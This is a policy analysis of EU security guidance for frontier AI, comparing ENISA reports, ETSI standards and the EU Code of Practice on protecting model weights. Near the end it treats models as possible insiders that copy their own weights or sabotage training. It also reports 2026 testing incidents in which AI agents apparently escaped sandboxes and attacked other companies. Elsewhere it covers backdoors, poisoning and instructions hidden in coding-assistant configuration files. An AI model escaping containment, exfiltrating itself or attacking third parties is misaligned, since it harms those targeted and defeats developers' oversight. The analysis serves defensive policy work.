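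In its discussion of data protection, ENISA warned that companies that consider only their own economic risk may accept very high security risks and keep postponing investment. It contrasted this with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which requires security measures to scale with the risk to the people whose data is involved. ENISA applied this principle only to personal data, but it could also give "proportionate protections" in EN 304 223 a clearer meaning if developers also had to consider the people a thief might harm with a stolen model.

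### The incidents behind the annual reports

ENISA's annual threat landscapes could in principle supply the missing likelihoods, because they count real incidents. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,875 incidents. ENISA (2026) published the next edition in September 2026, covering 8,257 incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). The Romanian news report *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE* (CursDeGuvernare) gives that edition's breakdown by motive.

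| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| Incidents | 4,875 | 8,257 |
| Denial-of-service attacks, which overload websites with traffic | 76.7% | 51.3% |
| Break-ins | 17.8% | 39.5% |
| Espionage campaigns | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Number of stolen or altered models | None given in the section on AI | None given in the press summaries |

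The two periods overlap by six months, so the totals cannot be added. The break-in figures may not be comparable, since the 2025 edition counts "intrusions" and Help Net Security reports "unauthorized access". A stolen model would presumably come under one of these headings, along with thousands of thefts of customer records and passwords.

ENISA relied mainly on public sources for both editions, with some anonymised information from EU member states and members of its partnership programme. Boutemeur and colleagues acknowledge that these sources give an incomplete picture. Attackers who use ransomware or take down websites often claim responsibility, but espionage usually becomes public six months to more than four years later. If a spy copied a model's weights in March 2025, ENISA might not have known about it in time for either edition, and the developer could not have reported the theft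 if it never noticed.

Even with perfect reporting, the frequency of an attack across the EU would be a poor guide to a frontier developer's risk. Few companies train frontier models. If attackers had stolen one of these models in 2025 and ENISA had counted the theft, it would have been about 0.01% of the incidents in the 2026 edition, but it could have done more harm than thousands of attacks on municipal websites. ENISA similarly considers ideologically motivated attacks common but low in impact, and espionage a significant strategic threat in the medium to long term, as CursDeGuvernare reported.

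### AI as a tool, a lure and a target

The 2025 edition discusses several threats under the heading of AI, and most of them do not involve attacking a model. Criminals use language models to write phishing emails and malware, and state-linked groups from China, Iran and North Korea use commercial chatbots mainly to help with research.

The best-known figure in the section also concerns attackers' use of AI. According to a report by the security company KnowBe4, over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI to some extent. ENISA's executive summary makes a much broader claim, that AI-supported phishing accounted for more than 80% of "observed social engineering activity worldwide", which also includes phone calls and other ways of tricking people.

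Criminals also use AI as a lure. For example, they set up fake websites for DeepSeek and other popular AI tools to install malware on visitors' computers. They can do this without using or attacking any AI system.

The section contains some examples of AI systems as targets. Attackers reportedly spread malware through poisoned models on hosting sites, which mainly harms the people who download the models. ENISA also describes a method of hiding malicious instructions in the configuration files that AI coding assistants read. It cites a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot as well, but does not describe an attack that exploited it.

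None of the examples is a theft of model weights. ENISA concluded from public evidence that misuse of AI tools was more common than direct attempts to compromise AI systems. This is plausible, but misuse is also much easier to see. Security companies can collect and count phishing emails because they reach many inboxes, whereas the theft of a model may leave no public trace.

### ENISA's assessments in 2026

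The 2026 edition again describes AI as both a tool for attackers and a target, according to CursDeGuvernare. ENISA found that criminals, state-linked groups and organisers of disinformation had all adopted AI during 2025, though often in a supporting role, as Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape* reported. The incident data ends in December 2025, so it does not cover attacks using or targeting models released in 2026.

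ENISA's more recent *State of Cybersecurity in the Union* report rated the threat level in the EU as substantial, according to UA.News' *ENISA assesses cyber threat level for the EU as substantial*. That article and TechCentral.ie's *European cyber security watchdog* both list phishing, fake audio and video, finding vulnerabilities and developing malware as attackers' main uses of AI. Both also mention that state-linked groups may steal intellectual property, which could include model weights, though neither article says so. In November 2026, Euronews reported ENISA's warning that AI was shortening the time it takes to exploit vulnerabilities, leaving defenders less time to fix them.

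Attackers' use of AI can make a frontier developer's description of its likely attackers out of date. Under the invented specification described earlier, the developer prepares for a criminal group of ten skilled people working for a year. If AI tools allowed three people to do the same work in four months, the developer would have to prepare for many more groups, including some that had previously lacked the staff. ENISA's warnings are a good reason to review such assumptions regularly, but the published summaries do not measure how much AI has reduced the effort an attack takes.

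### Using the catalogue for a specification

The catalogue is most useful for finding omissions. A team checking the invented specification against ENISA's list of attackers would remember to consider competitors and states. The entry on mishandling would lead them to ask what happens if an engineer accidentally puts the weights in a public folder. These checks take an afternoon and could reveal a serious gap.

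A shared vocabulary would also help regulators compare reports from different developers, but ENISA's terms are not consistent enough for this. The terms "model disclosure", "ML model confidentiality" and "elevation of privilege" overlap. In information security, elevation of privilege normally means gaining unauthorised permissions, but part of ENISA's entry for it describes what EN 304 223 calls membership inference. A specification that uses these terms would need its own definitions.

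The catalogue is much less useful for deciding how strong the protections should be. A developer could consider all 74 threats and still not know whether to prepare for a teenager with downloaded scripts or an intelligence service. Multi-factor authentication might stop the teenager, but an intelligence service could recruit an administrator who already has access, so the developer would also need controls on its own staff.

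ENISA had good reason to leave this decision open, because its catalogue covers systems as different as medical software and driverless cars, whose likely attackers differ greatly. Frontier developers are a much narrower group with similar assets to protect, so the sector-specific assessment that ENISA postponed in 2020 would be more practical for them. It could begin with security levels based on the attackers a developer has to stop.

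## ENISA's good practices for securing AI

After its 2020 catalogue of threats, ENISA published *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), which links attacks on machine learning to 37 security controls. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), written for ENISA, sorts existing guidance into three layers. Both contain controls useful to a frontier developer, but ENISA did not specify how strong the controls should be, and the framework's last layer has no obvious place for a general-purpose model.

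### The 2021 classification of algorithms

ENISA wrote the 2021 report for project teams that build or use machine learning. The agency reviewed more than 200 documents, about half of them on security, and consulted its expert working group.

It then classified 40 common algorithms by the data they process and how they learn. Supervised algorithms learn from labelled examples, unsupervised ones find patterns in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning algorithms learn by trial and error. The classification was meant to show which threats apply to which algorithms. For instance, an attacker can corrupt training labels only if the algorithm learns from labels.

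ENISA lists GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a supervised classification algorithm, like the methods that tell cats from dogs. This is technically defensible because a language model repeatedly picks the next piece of text from a fixed list. But the operator of an image classifier can limit its output to one word, while a chatbot's users expect whole paragraphs, so several of ENISA's security controls suit the classifier much better.

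### Tracing a leaked model to its controls

ENISA identified six main threats, some with sub-threats. For each threat, it listed vulnerabilities, matched them to controls and gave examples of how to implement most of the controls.

"Model disclosure", a leak of the model's parameter values, is the sub-threat closest to the theft of weights. ENISA considered it possible at every stage from model design to monitoring. The table shows the related entries in ENISA's lists. The first five rows relate to the broader threat of model or data disclosure, and the last two to model disclosure itself.

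| Vulnerability | Control | Example of implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor management of access rights | Role-based access with the fewest permissions possible | Separate duties between people |
| Disclosure scenarios nobody has identified | Risk analysis of the application | Use a formal method for analysing risks |
| Weak protection of access to model components | Policies on identity, authentication and access | Multi-factor authentication |
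| No process for keeping components secure | Regular review of attacks and defences | Technical and organisational audits |
| Sensitive data left unprotected in test environments | Protection for test environments | Remove or disguise sensitive data |
| Too much information available about the model | Publish less about it | A policy for classifying information |
| Too much information in the model's outputs | Return less to users | Hide the gradients an attacker could use |

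Separating duties could stop the lone administrator in the earlier example if one person controlled the storage and another controlled the decryption key. The last control is harder to apply to a chatbot. ENISA's example is a classifier that returns its answer without the probability. A frontier developer can similarly withhold the probabilities of individual words, but it still has to return the text, which is what someone training an imitation model needs. ENISA also warned that attackers often need very little information.

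Three relevant controls are missing from these rows because ENISA linked them to other threats:

- Encryption and network tools that prevent data leaks come under data security, which ENISA linked only to poisoning.
- Detecting and responding to security incidents is linked only to evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs that cause wrong outputs.
- Security requirements in suppliers' contracts are linked to compromised components and system failures. Yet ENISA named a contract with a poorly secured third party as a possible cause of model disclosure.

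A team that started from the threat, as the tables encourage, could miss these measures, though it would find them by working through all 37 controls. ENISA also left threats to supporting infrastructure out of its analysis, so a team would need other guidance on securing the servers that hold the weights.

### The limits of the 37 controls

Of the 37 controls, 11 are organisational, 10 are technical and 16 are specific to machine learning. Most of the organisational and technical controls came from established standards, while the machine-learning controls came mainly from research papers. ENISA acknowledged that nobody had validated the machine-learning controls in depth, and called for standardised benchmarks to compare them. It also warned that attackers who adapt their methods may get round some of these controls.

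Some of the machine-learning controls would be impractical for frontier models. ENISA recommended making models explainable, even if developers had to simplify them, and suggested using regression instead of deep neural networks where necessary. A company whose product is a large neural network cannot follow that advice. Enlarging the training data can dilute poisoned data meant to degrade a model's performance, but ENISA considered it less suitable against backdoors, which an attacker activates later with a particular input.

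ENISA's example of a test for backdoors, a technique called STRIP, has similar limits. A tester alters the inputs and observes how random the predictions become, because a backdoor trigger may keep producing the same answer however much the rest of the input changes. ENISA described STRIP as a check for classification algorithms and noted that it may be too slow for large data sets.

ENISA was clearer than ETSI about what "proportionate" should mean. It wanted protections to be proportional to each application's threat level, but did not define any threat levels.

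### The three layers of the 2023 framework

The European Commission asked ENISA for a collection of good practices because standards for the AI Act would probably not be ready before the act took effect. ENISA's earlier reports had also left gaps, including infrastructure and parts of the supply chain. Polemi and Praça worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which focused on high-risk AI systems. The final act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk came a year after their framework.

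| Layer | Content | Examples of documents it points to |
|---|---|---|
| I. Cybersecurity foundations | Risk management, types of attacker, certification and EU law | ISO/IEC 27002 on security controls; the Critical Security Controls; ENISA's threat landscapes |
| II. AI-specific practice | Assets, threats, controls and testing | ENISA's 2020 and 2021 reports; the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST; MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on machine learning |
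| III. Sector-specific practice | Advice for energy, health, cars and telecommunications | EU guidance on medical devices; a joint ENISA report on autonomous driving |

An organisation starts with the security of its ordinary computer systems, then adds measures for AI and finally those for its sector. This order makes sense because a thief may be able to copy a model with just a stolen password. In a survey of 139 machine-learning practitioners that Polemi and Praça cite, most of the reported attacks concerned ordinary infrastructure, while only 2.1% involved evasion and 1.4% poisoning. These figures may be too low because poisoning is easy to miss.

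### What a frontier developer would do in each layer

In Layer I, a frontier developer would list its assets, including buildings, networks, data and staff, then identify the threats to each, estimate the risks and choose controls. Polemi and Praça also advise organisations to analyse likely attackers by their means, motive and opportunity, which would help a developer decide which defences it needs. For example, an administrator already has the opportunity to copy the weights, while a foreign intelligence service has the means but may first have to recruit an insider.

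Under Layer I, as under EN 304 223, the developer would still decide how much to spend on controls by comparing their cost with their benefits, and would determine which risks to accept. Some of the listed ENISA publications on risk assessment are also old, including a 2009 guide to cloud computing that was written long before anyone rented thousands of accelerators to train a language model.

Layer II assumes that the AI system runs on trusted hardware. For a frontier developer, establishing that trust is a large part of the security work. Layer I covers physical equipment only in general terms. An annex lists ETSI's 2022 report on the role of hardware in AI security, but a developer would have to read that report for the details.

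The developer would then look up threats to its model and the matching controls. For model or data disclosure, Layer II shortens the 2021 list to two measures, access control and federated learning. In federated learning, several servers train a model on their own data without sharing that data. This protects the data, but each server normally receives a copy of the model. A developer that used federated learning to protect its weights could therefore end up with more copies to guard.

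Layer III has no entry for companies that develop general-purpose models. The telecommunications entry mentions chatbots, but only as customer support tools. A frontier developer would find no additional security measures there unless it also operated in one of the four sectors.

### Whether a general-purpose model fits a sector

Polemi and Praça included the four sectors for which they had found relevant guidelines, so they did not mean the list to be complete. They also designed the framework to accommodate later developments in all three layers. ENISA could therefore add frontier AI development as a fifth sector, with its own attackers, controls and tests.

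This would work fairly well for theft, because the consequences of a stolen model depend little on its legitimate customers' industry. Polemi and Praça also recommend that companies use information sharing and analysis centres, where members exchange warnings about attacks. A centre for frontier developers could warn all of them about a method an intruder had used against one of them.

Misuse and failures fit less well, because they depend on what customers do with a model. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise patient records, and an electricity company uses the same model to plan repairs. The hospital needs controls on patient data, while the electricity company needs to keep a manipulated answer from affecting its network. Each can use the advice for its sector, but neither can inspect the weights or the training data, so the model's developer would have to secure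 those for both.

The developer's duties could go in Layer II and the customers' duties could stay in Layer III. But Layer II applies to every organisation that uses AI, in any industry, and has no higher level for the most capable models. ENISA would have to add that level to make the framework a security specification for frontier developers.

### The survey of national authorities

Polemi and Praça also surveyed national authorities responsible for cybersecurity or AI. Ten member states replied to the 30-question survey. Polemi and Praça concluded that the authorities' readiness was low.

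| Subject | Answers from the ten member states |
|---|---|
| Guidance on AI security | Two provided guidance on managing risks throughout an AI system's life |
| Environments for testing products | Three had them, but none was specific to AI |
| Incidents involving AI | Three would use their ordinary cybersecurity procedures |
| Criteria for assessing security controls | One published criteria that also covered AI in the cloud |
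| Auditors or certification bodies for AI security | None specific to AI |
| Mandatory, regularly updated risk assessments for AI | None |

Ten replies from 27 member states are too few to give a reliable picture of the EU. The authorities that answered may also have been better prepared than the rest, in which case overall readiness was lower than their answers indicate. The answers predate the AI Act, so they do not show what these authorities can do now.

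Several respondents expected the act to provide the guidance they lacked. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, so its expertise now matters more to frontier developers than the readiness of national authorities.

### Certification and missing standards

ENISA also supports cybersecurity certification under the EU framework that the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 established. A certification scheme sets requirements and procedures, and an evaluator checks a product or service against them. The main international standard for these evaluations is ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria. An evaluator could use it to assess a server that hosts an AI model.

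Polemi and Praça reported that methods for working out what a certification scheme for AI products should require were "not available yet". They expected such schemes in the following years. They called for assessments throughout a system's life because AI systems change, and a certificate based on fixed requirements can quickly become outdated.

Polemi and Praça were inconsistent about whether new standards were needed. In discussing Layer I, they wrote that no new standards or laws were necessary, only guidelines, good practices and tools. But their annex has 12 entries for ISO/IEC documents on AI, seven marked as under development, and one of those seven is also listed as already published. ENISA (2023) published a separate report on AI standards, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, in March of that year.

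ETSI has since filled some of the gaps:

- EN 304 223 gives organisations a common list of security requirements for AI.
- TS 104 008 provides a procedure for continuous assessment.
- *Security Testing of AI*, which Polemi and Praça knew as a draft, came out as a technical report in 2024.
- ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) updated a document that the framework's annex lists in its 2021 edition.

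There is no agreed test for the protection of model weights yet, though TS 104 216 may eventually provide one. ENISA could gain more influence over standards if EU legislators adopt the proposed new Cybersecurity Act, but its reported role in assessing harmonised standards would not by itself create a certification scheme for frontier models.

### What EN 304 223 takes from the framework

ETSI cites ENISA's multilayer framework in EN 304 223 under Principles 2 (secure design), 3 (threats and risks), 9 (testing) and 12 (monitoring). ETSI places such references at the start of a principle as background reading, so an assessor cannot fail a developer for ignoring ENISA's advice.

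The references also apply to whole principles and do not specify a layer or page. Under Principle 3, the most useful material is probably the advice on analysing attackers' means, motive and opportunity. A developer can use this advice in its threat analysis, but the reference does not restore the duty to document attackers that the UK government removed from its draft code. Under Principle 9, the reference to ENISA leads to a summary of ETSI's own draft report on testing.

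EN 304 223 does not list ENISA's 2021 report, which has the detailed tables of controls, among its 25 references. Readers can find it through the multilayer framework, which cites it in Layer II. The omission matters most for Principle 12, which only recommends analysing logs. The 2021 report advises organisations to collect logs, set up systems to detect attacks on their machine-learning applications and give incident response teams the means to act.

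## How far these texts fill in the EU Code of Practice's security measures

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice comes closer to a security specification for frontier models than anything from ETSI or ENISA. Providers that sign it must name the attackers they are preparing for and implement 25 listed security measures, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The ETSI and ENISA texts cover most of the same subjects, but usually in more general terms, so they supply few of the details that the EU code leaves open.

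### The security commitment

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and published the chapter on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to secure their models.

The chapter is voluntary and applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. Its chairs assumed it would cover five to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, so they could be more specific than ETSI, whose standard also has to suit small firms. But the AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission narrows the scope, the code may also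 have to suit companies with very different resources.

In Commitment 6, on security, signatories commit to protecting their models and physical infrastructure so that the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release remain acceptable. This gives them a clearer test than "proportionate protections" in EN 304 223, because systemic risks are risks to society and not just to the company. The commitment applies throughout a model's life, until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

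A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model. As openly available models improve, more of a provider's older models become exempt without any change to the text.

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and take into account the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models. EN 304 223 does not require such a goal.

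The measure does not name state intelligence services. A provider could leave them out by arguing that it does not expect them to attack, although this would be hard to defend for one of the world's most capable models. The measure also does not require the provider to state how many people or how much money and time the attackers have.

Measure 6.2 requires signatories to implement the security mitigations in Appendix 4, which they can phase in as a model becomes more capable. They can also replace a listed mitigation, for example if it does not suit their computer systems, as long as the replacement achieves the same objective.

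### Reporting and raising the level of protection

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on it. The report describes the security goal, the mitigations and how they meet the goal, and justifies any replacement mitigations. Signatories update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models that have not changed.

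The weights exist long before the model reaches the market, so the AI Office may receive the report months after a thief could have stolen them. The Office should already have the provider's general safety and security framework, but that describes the mitigations only at a high level.

The framework also links security to what models can do. For each of the main systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, the EU code requires the provider to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and to describe the mitigations it would need at each level. For example, before training a model that can break into a company network unaided, a provider could decide to require two employees to approve any use of the decryption key. The code would not require that particular rule.

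The EU code therefore covers three of the six questions for a security specification fairly well: which assets to protect, which controls to use and when to raise the protection. It leaves the provider to describe the attacker. It is more specific than EN 304 223 about how strong the controls should be and how to check them, but still leaves a lot open.

### The mitigations in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 lists 25 objectives in five groups, each with at least one mitigation:

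- General security (4.1) covers the company's network and devices. Signatories use multi-factor authentication, strong passwords and 802.1x, a standard for checking devices before they join a network. They also filter email, restrict removable media and install software updates.
- Protection of unreleased weights (4.2) covers storage, transport and use. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that stores weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. They encrypt stored weights, decrypt them only into temporary memory, use confidential computing where appropriate and restrict entry to data centres.
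- Interfaces to the weights (4.3) include any software or person with access to them. Signatories authorise each one explicitly, review the software for weaknesses, limit how fast data can come out and keep the number of people with less restricted access low.
- Insider threats (4.4) include employees, contractors and the models themselves. Signatories carry out background checks, train staff to recognise insider threats, run models in sandboxes (closed test environments) and check training data for tampering.
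- Security assurance (4.5) covers testing, detection and response. Signatories use outside reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties, which pay people for reporting weaknesses. They also test the integrity of their staff, monitor all networks and devices for attacks, and have a team to respond.

"Unreleased" apparently means that the public cannot download the weights, since Commitment 6 stops applying once they are publicly downloadable. The commitment would therefore still cover a model that customers use only through an API.

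Only two of the 25 mitigations set a numerical minimum. Encryption must provide at least 256-bit security, and signatories must check at least every six months who has access to the weights. Five mitigations, including confidential computing, outside reviews and red-teaming, apply only "as appropriate". The sentence on encryption contains both "always" and "as appropriate", so a signatory could argue that it allows exceptions.

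### Comparison with the ETSI and ENISA texts

The table compares Appendix 4 with EN 304 223, TS 104 033 on AI computing platforms, and ENISA's publications. It splits three of the appendix's five groups of measures because each covers more than one problem.

"Same or stricter" means the text requires at least as much as the EU code. "General wording only" means the text covers the subject but is less specific or only recommends action. ENISA's texts are guidance, so they cannot be marked "Same or stricter".

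| Group in Appendix 4 | EN 304 223 | TS 104 033 | ENISA texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | General wording only (5.2.2-1, 5.4.1-1) | General wording only (5.1.2) | General wording only (2021 report, access policies; 2023 framework, Layer I) |
| 4.2 Weights in storage and transit | General wording only (5.2.1-1, 5.2.1-4.2) | General wording only (5.1.4.1, 5.2.2) | General wording only (2021 report, data security) |
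| 4.2 Weights in use | General wording only (5.2.1-4.2) | General wording only (5.2.3) | General wording only (2023 framework, Layer I) |
| 4.3 Interfaces to the weights | General wording only (5.2.2-1, 5.2.2-2) | General wording only (5.1.2, 5.2.6) | General wording only (2021 report, role-based access) |
| 4.4 Dishonest staff | Silent | General wording only (5.2.4, 5.2.7) | General wording only (2021 report, separation of duties) |
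| 4.4 Models that escape or copy themselves | General wording only (5.1.2-6) | Silent | Silent |
| 4.4 Tampered training data | Same or stricter (5.2.1-4.1) | General wording only (5.2.2) | General wording only (2021 report, controls against poisoning) |
| 4.5 Outside reviews and red-teaming | General wording only (5.2.5-2.1) | Silent | General wording only (2021 report, audits) |
| 4.5 Detection, reporting and response | General wording only (5.2.2-4, 5.2.2-5, 5.4.2-2) | General wording only (5.1.6) | General wording only (2021 report, incident response) |

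The highest mark goes only to the EU code's requirement that signatories check training data for signs of tampering. ETSI also requires developers to clean the data, and to repeat the process when they revise a model in response to user feedback.

Some individual ETSI requirements are stricter than the EU code, although the rows as a whole are not. For instance, TS 104 033 bans remote access to root accounts, which Appendix 4 does not mention. EN 304 223 has a principle on disposing of models and data. Commitment 6 ends when a provider securely deletes the weights, but Appendix 4 does not describe how to do so.

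### Stored weights

The most useful difference for stored weights is that the EU code requires signatories to keep a register of every machine that holds a copy. EN 304 223 requires an inventory of assets, but a developer could enter a model there once even if copies of its weights were on 40 machines.

The EU code is also more precise about encryption. A provider that used 128-bit keys, as in ETSI's example for AI computing platforms, could conform to TS 104 033 but would fall short of the EU code's 256 bits.

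This would make little difference to an ordinary thief. A machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key, so an attacker would do better to steal the key or wait until a server decrypts the weights. To guard against key theft, the EU code requires signatories to store keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect them.

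For the second problem, the EU code specifies confidential computing with attestation, where appropriate. TS 104 033 requires neither, but its annexes explain step by step how to set up confidential computing, which the EU code does not. This is probably the best example of an ETSI text filling in a measure from the EU code.

### Limits on interfaces

The API provision in EN 304 223 covers access by customers and outside collaborators, while Appendix 4.3 of the Code covers any software with access to the weights, including internal tools. A faulty internal tool might leak the weights themselves, whereas a customer's requests normally return only the model's answers.

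The EU code gives output rate limiting as an example of how to make theft harder. This resembles the daily cap in the invented specification, but the code does not specify how much data may leave or how quickly. One signatory could set a limit of 20 gigabytes a day and another 2,000, and the higher limit would let a thief copy the 2,000-gigabyte model from the earlier example in one day.

The six-monthly access check also needs support from other controls. An engineer who changed jobs the day after a check could keep his access for about 180 days. Under the invented specification's cap, he could copy out a compressed version of the weights in 25 days.

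### Insiders, including the models themselves

The background checks in Appendix 4.4 apply to employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or could reasonably obtain it. They also apply to people with access to the systems that control who can reach the weights. EN 304 223 has no provision on dishonest staff, although limited permissions and separate development environments would make theft harder for them.

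TS 104 033 goes a little further by requiring platforms to restrict what administrators can do with logs, which would make it harder for an administrator who copied the weights to erase the evidence. ENISA's 2021 advice to separate duties goes beyond Appendix 4 in one respect, because Appendix 4 does not require two people to approve access to the weights.

A lone administrator with a clean record could therefore pass the background check and still copy the weights. But the security goal must include insiders, so the provider would have to explain to the AI Office how its defences would stop him. Checking defences against the goal can therefore reveal gaps that remain after a list of mitigations is complete.

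Appendix 4.4 also treats models as possible insiders that might copy their own weights out of the company or sabotage training or use. ENISA's 2020 catalogue lists only people and organisations as attackers. Provision 5.1.2-6 of EN 304 223 would help because it limits a model's permissions on other systems, but ETSI did not write it to stop models from escaping.

Incidents in 2026 showed that sandboxes can fail. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that more than 700 OpenAI agents joined in an attack on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during testing. These agents broke into another company and were not reported to have stolen their own weights. But sandboxing is the only mitigation the EU code lists against a model stealing its own weights, and an agent that can leave its sandbox has overcome it. The EU code does not specify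 how to test a sandbox.

### Outside testing of security

The EU code calls for independent validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and for outside reviews only "as appropriate". A provider with a large security team could therefore decide that it needs no outside review. EN 304 223 recommends independent testers without this condition, but it does not require them either.

The EU code has much firmer requirements for testing what a model can do than for testing how well it is secured. Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. An outside expert may therefore test whether a model can help with a cyberattack without anyone outside the company testing whether the model could be stolen.

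A provider that commissions an outside security review must include any available report in its submission to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality agreements. This could discourage some providers from commissioning reviews they do not strictly need.

### Which standards the EU code names

Commitment 6, the reporting rules and Appendix 4 do not name any ETSI or ENISA document. Appendix 4 does mention the 802.1x standard, which only covers network access.

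In their reports to the AI Office, signatories describe how far their security aligns with "relevant international standards or other relevant guidance". The Code's only example is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND that grades security by the attackers it should stop. Signatories could also cite EN 304 223, TS 104 033 for their platforms, or an ENISA report for their choice of controls.

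*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also states in its recitals that signatories may be able to use such standards, but only where they cover the chapter's provisions. EN 304 223 does not cover most of the provisions in Appendix 4 in enough detail.

### What conformity with EN 304 223 would prove

If a provider sent the AI Office a favourable assessment against EN 304 223 and a list of claims about its security, the assessment would support some claims better than others.

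| Claim | Support from conformity with EN 304 223 |
|---|---|
| We check training data for tampering | Strong (5.2.1-4.1) |
| Outsiders can report weaknesses to us | Fairly strong: the policy must be public, but the channel need not be secure (5.2.2-4) |
| We can respond to a break-in | Partial: the provider must test its incident plan, but need not have a team watching for alerts (5.2.2-5) |
| We know where every copy of the weights is | Partial: the inventory may not list each copy (5.2.1-1) |
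| We encrypt stored weights with 256-bit security | None |
| We have vetted everyone with access to the weights | None |
| Our defences would stop the attackers in our security goal | None |

The last claim matters most because Measure 6.2 requires the mitigations to meet the security goal. The provider needs separate evidence for that claim, such as red-team results.

A provider also could not use the assessment to justify replacing a mitigation from Appendix 4. For example, a provider that does not use a Trusted Platform Module has to show that its alternative protects the weights from unauthorised access, and conformity with "proportionate protections" would not show this.

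Samwald and colleagues describe the EU Code of Practice as a guide for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act, but state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Whether to leave the details to providers

The case for flexibility is that providers know their own systems and that methods change quickly. A company that trains its models in its own data centres may need different controls from one that rents computing power. The EU code allows for such differences and encourages providers to find more efficient methods that are at least as safe. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued for industry practices that evolve quickly alongside government oversight.

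Another reason is secrecy, since a public document that described a developer's alarms, response times and traffic limits would help a thief plan around them. But that is no reason to withhold the details from a regulator. Signatories already have to give the AI Office unredacted reports, unless a national security law requires redactions, and the AI Act obliges the office to keep the information confidential.

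This arrangement carries some risk, because an archive of every frontier developer's defences would be an attractive target for spies. National security laws might also force a provider to redact the parts of its report that the AI Office would most need to see, such as those about attacks by states.

The main objection to flexibility is that the results are hard to compare. Two providers might both promise to withstand organised criminals, but one could mean ten people working for a year and the other could mean three people working for a month. Both would have named an attacker, but the first would need much stronger defences. The AI Office would have to notice the difference and ask each provider what it meant.

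Enforcement is also difficult if regulators have to rely on what providers tell them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

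This would require staff, and Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. A year earlier, the EU code's chairs had called for an AI safety unit of 100, though the two figures may not refer to the same team. The chairs also wanted the chapter reviewed regularly, for example every two years, which would partly address the worry that rules will become outdated.

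As with EN 304 223, the objections are stronger for attackers and tests than for controls. For example, a common definition of an organised criminal group would not reveal anyone's defences. RAND's levels could provide that definition, but the EU code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance.

### The Commission's requests since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The limit is the higher of the two amounts, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

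Two days before the powers took effect, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their hacking incidents before making them public. The officials were still deciding whether to follow up formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The first formal requests for information followed in late August, but sources disagree about the date. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on the requests on 26 August.

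Probably only some of the companies that received requests had to answer questions about security. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and the other asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, likewise reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

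The Commission did not initially name the recipients. It left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

Mondaq describes information requests to model providers as legally binding, although the documents' title, "Simple request for information", could suggest that a reply was optional. The AI Act does let companies ignore simple requests about certain AI systems. Under Article 91, the Commission can require model providers to supply documents that show compliance with Article 55, and a provider risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the replies are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

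The Commission is preparing for this by building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These should help it check what a model can do, but to check how well the weights are protected, it would also need to examine the provider's systems.

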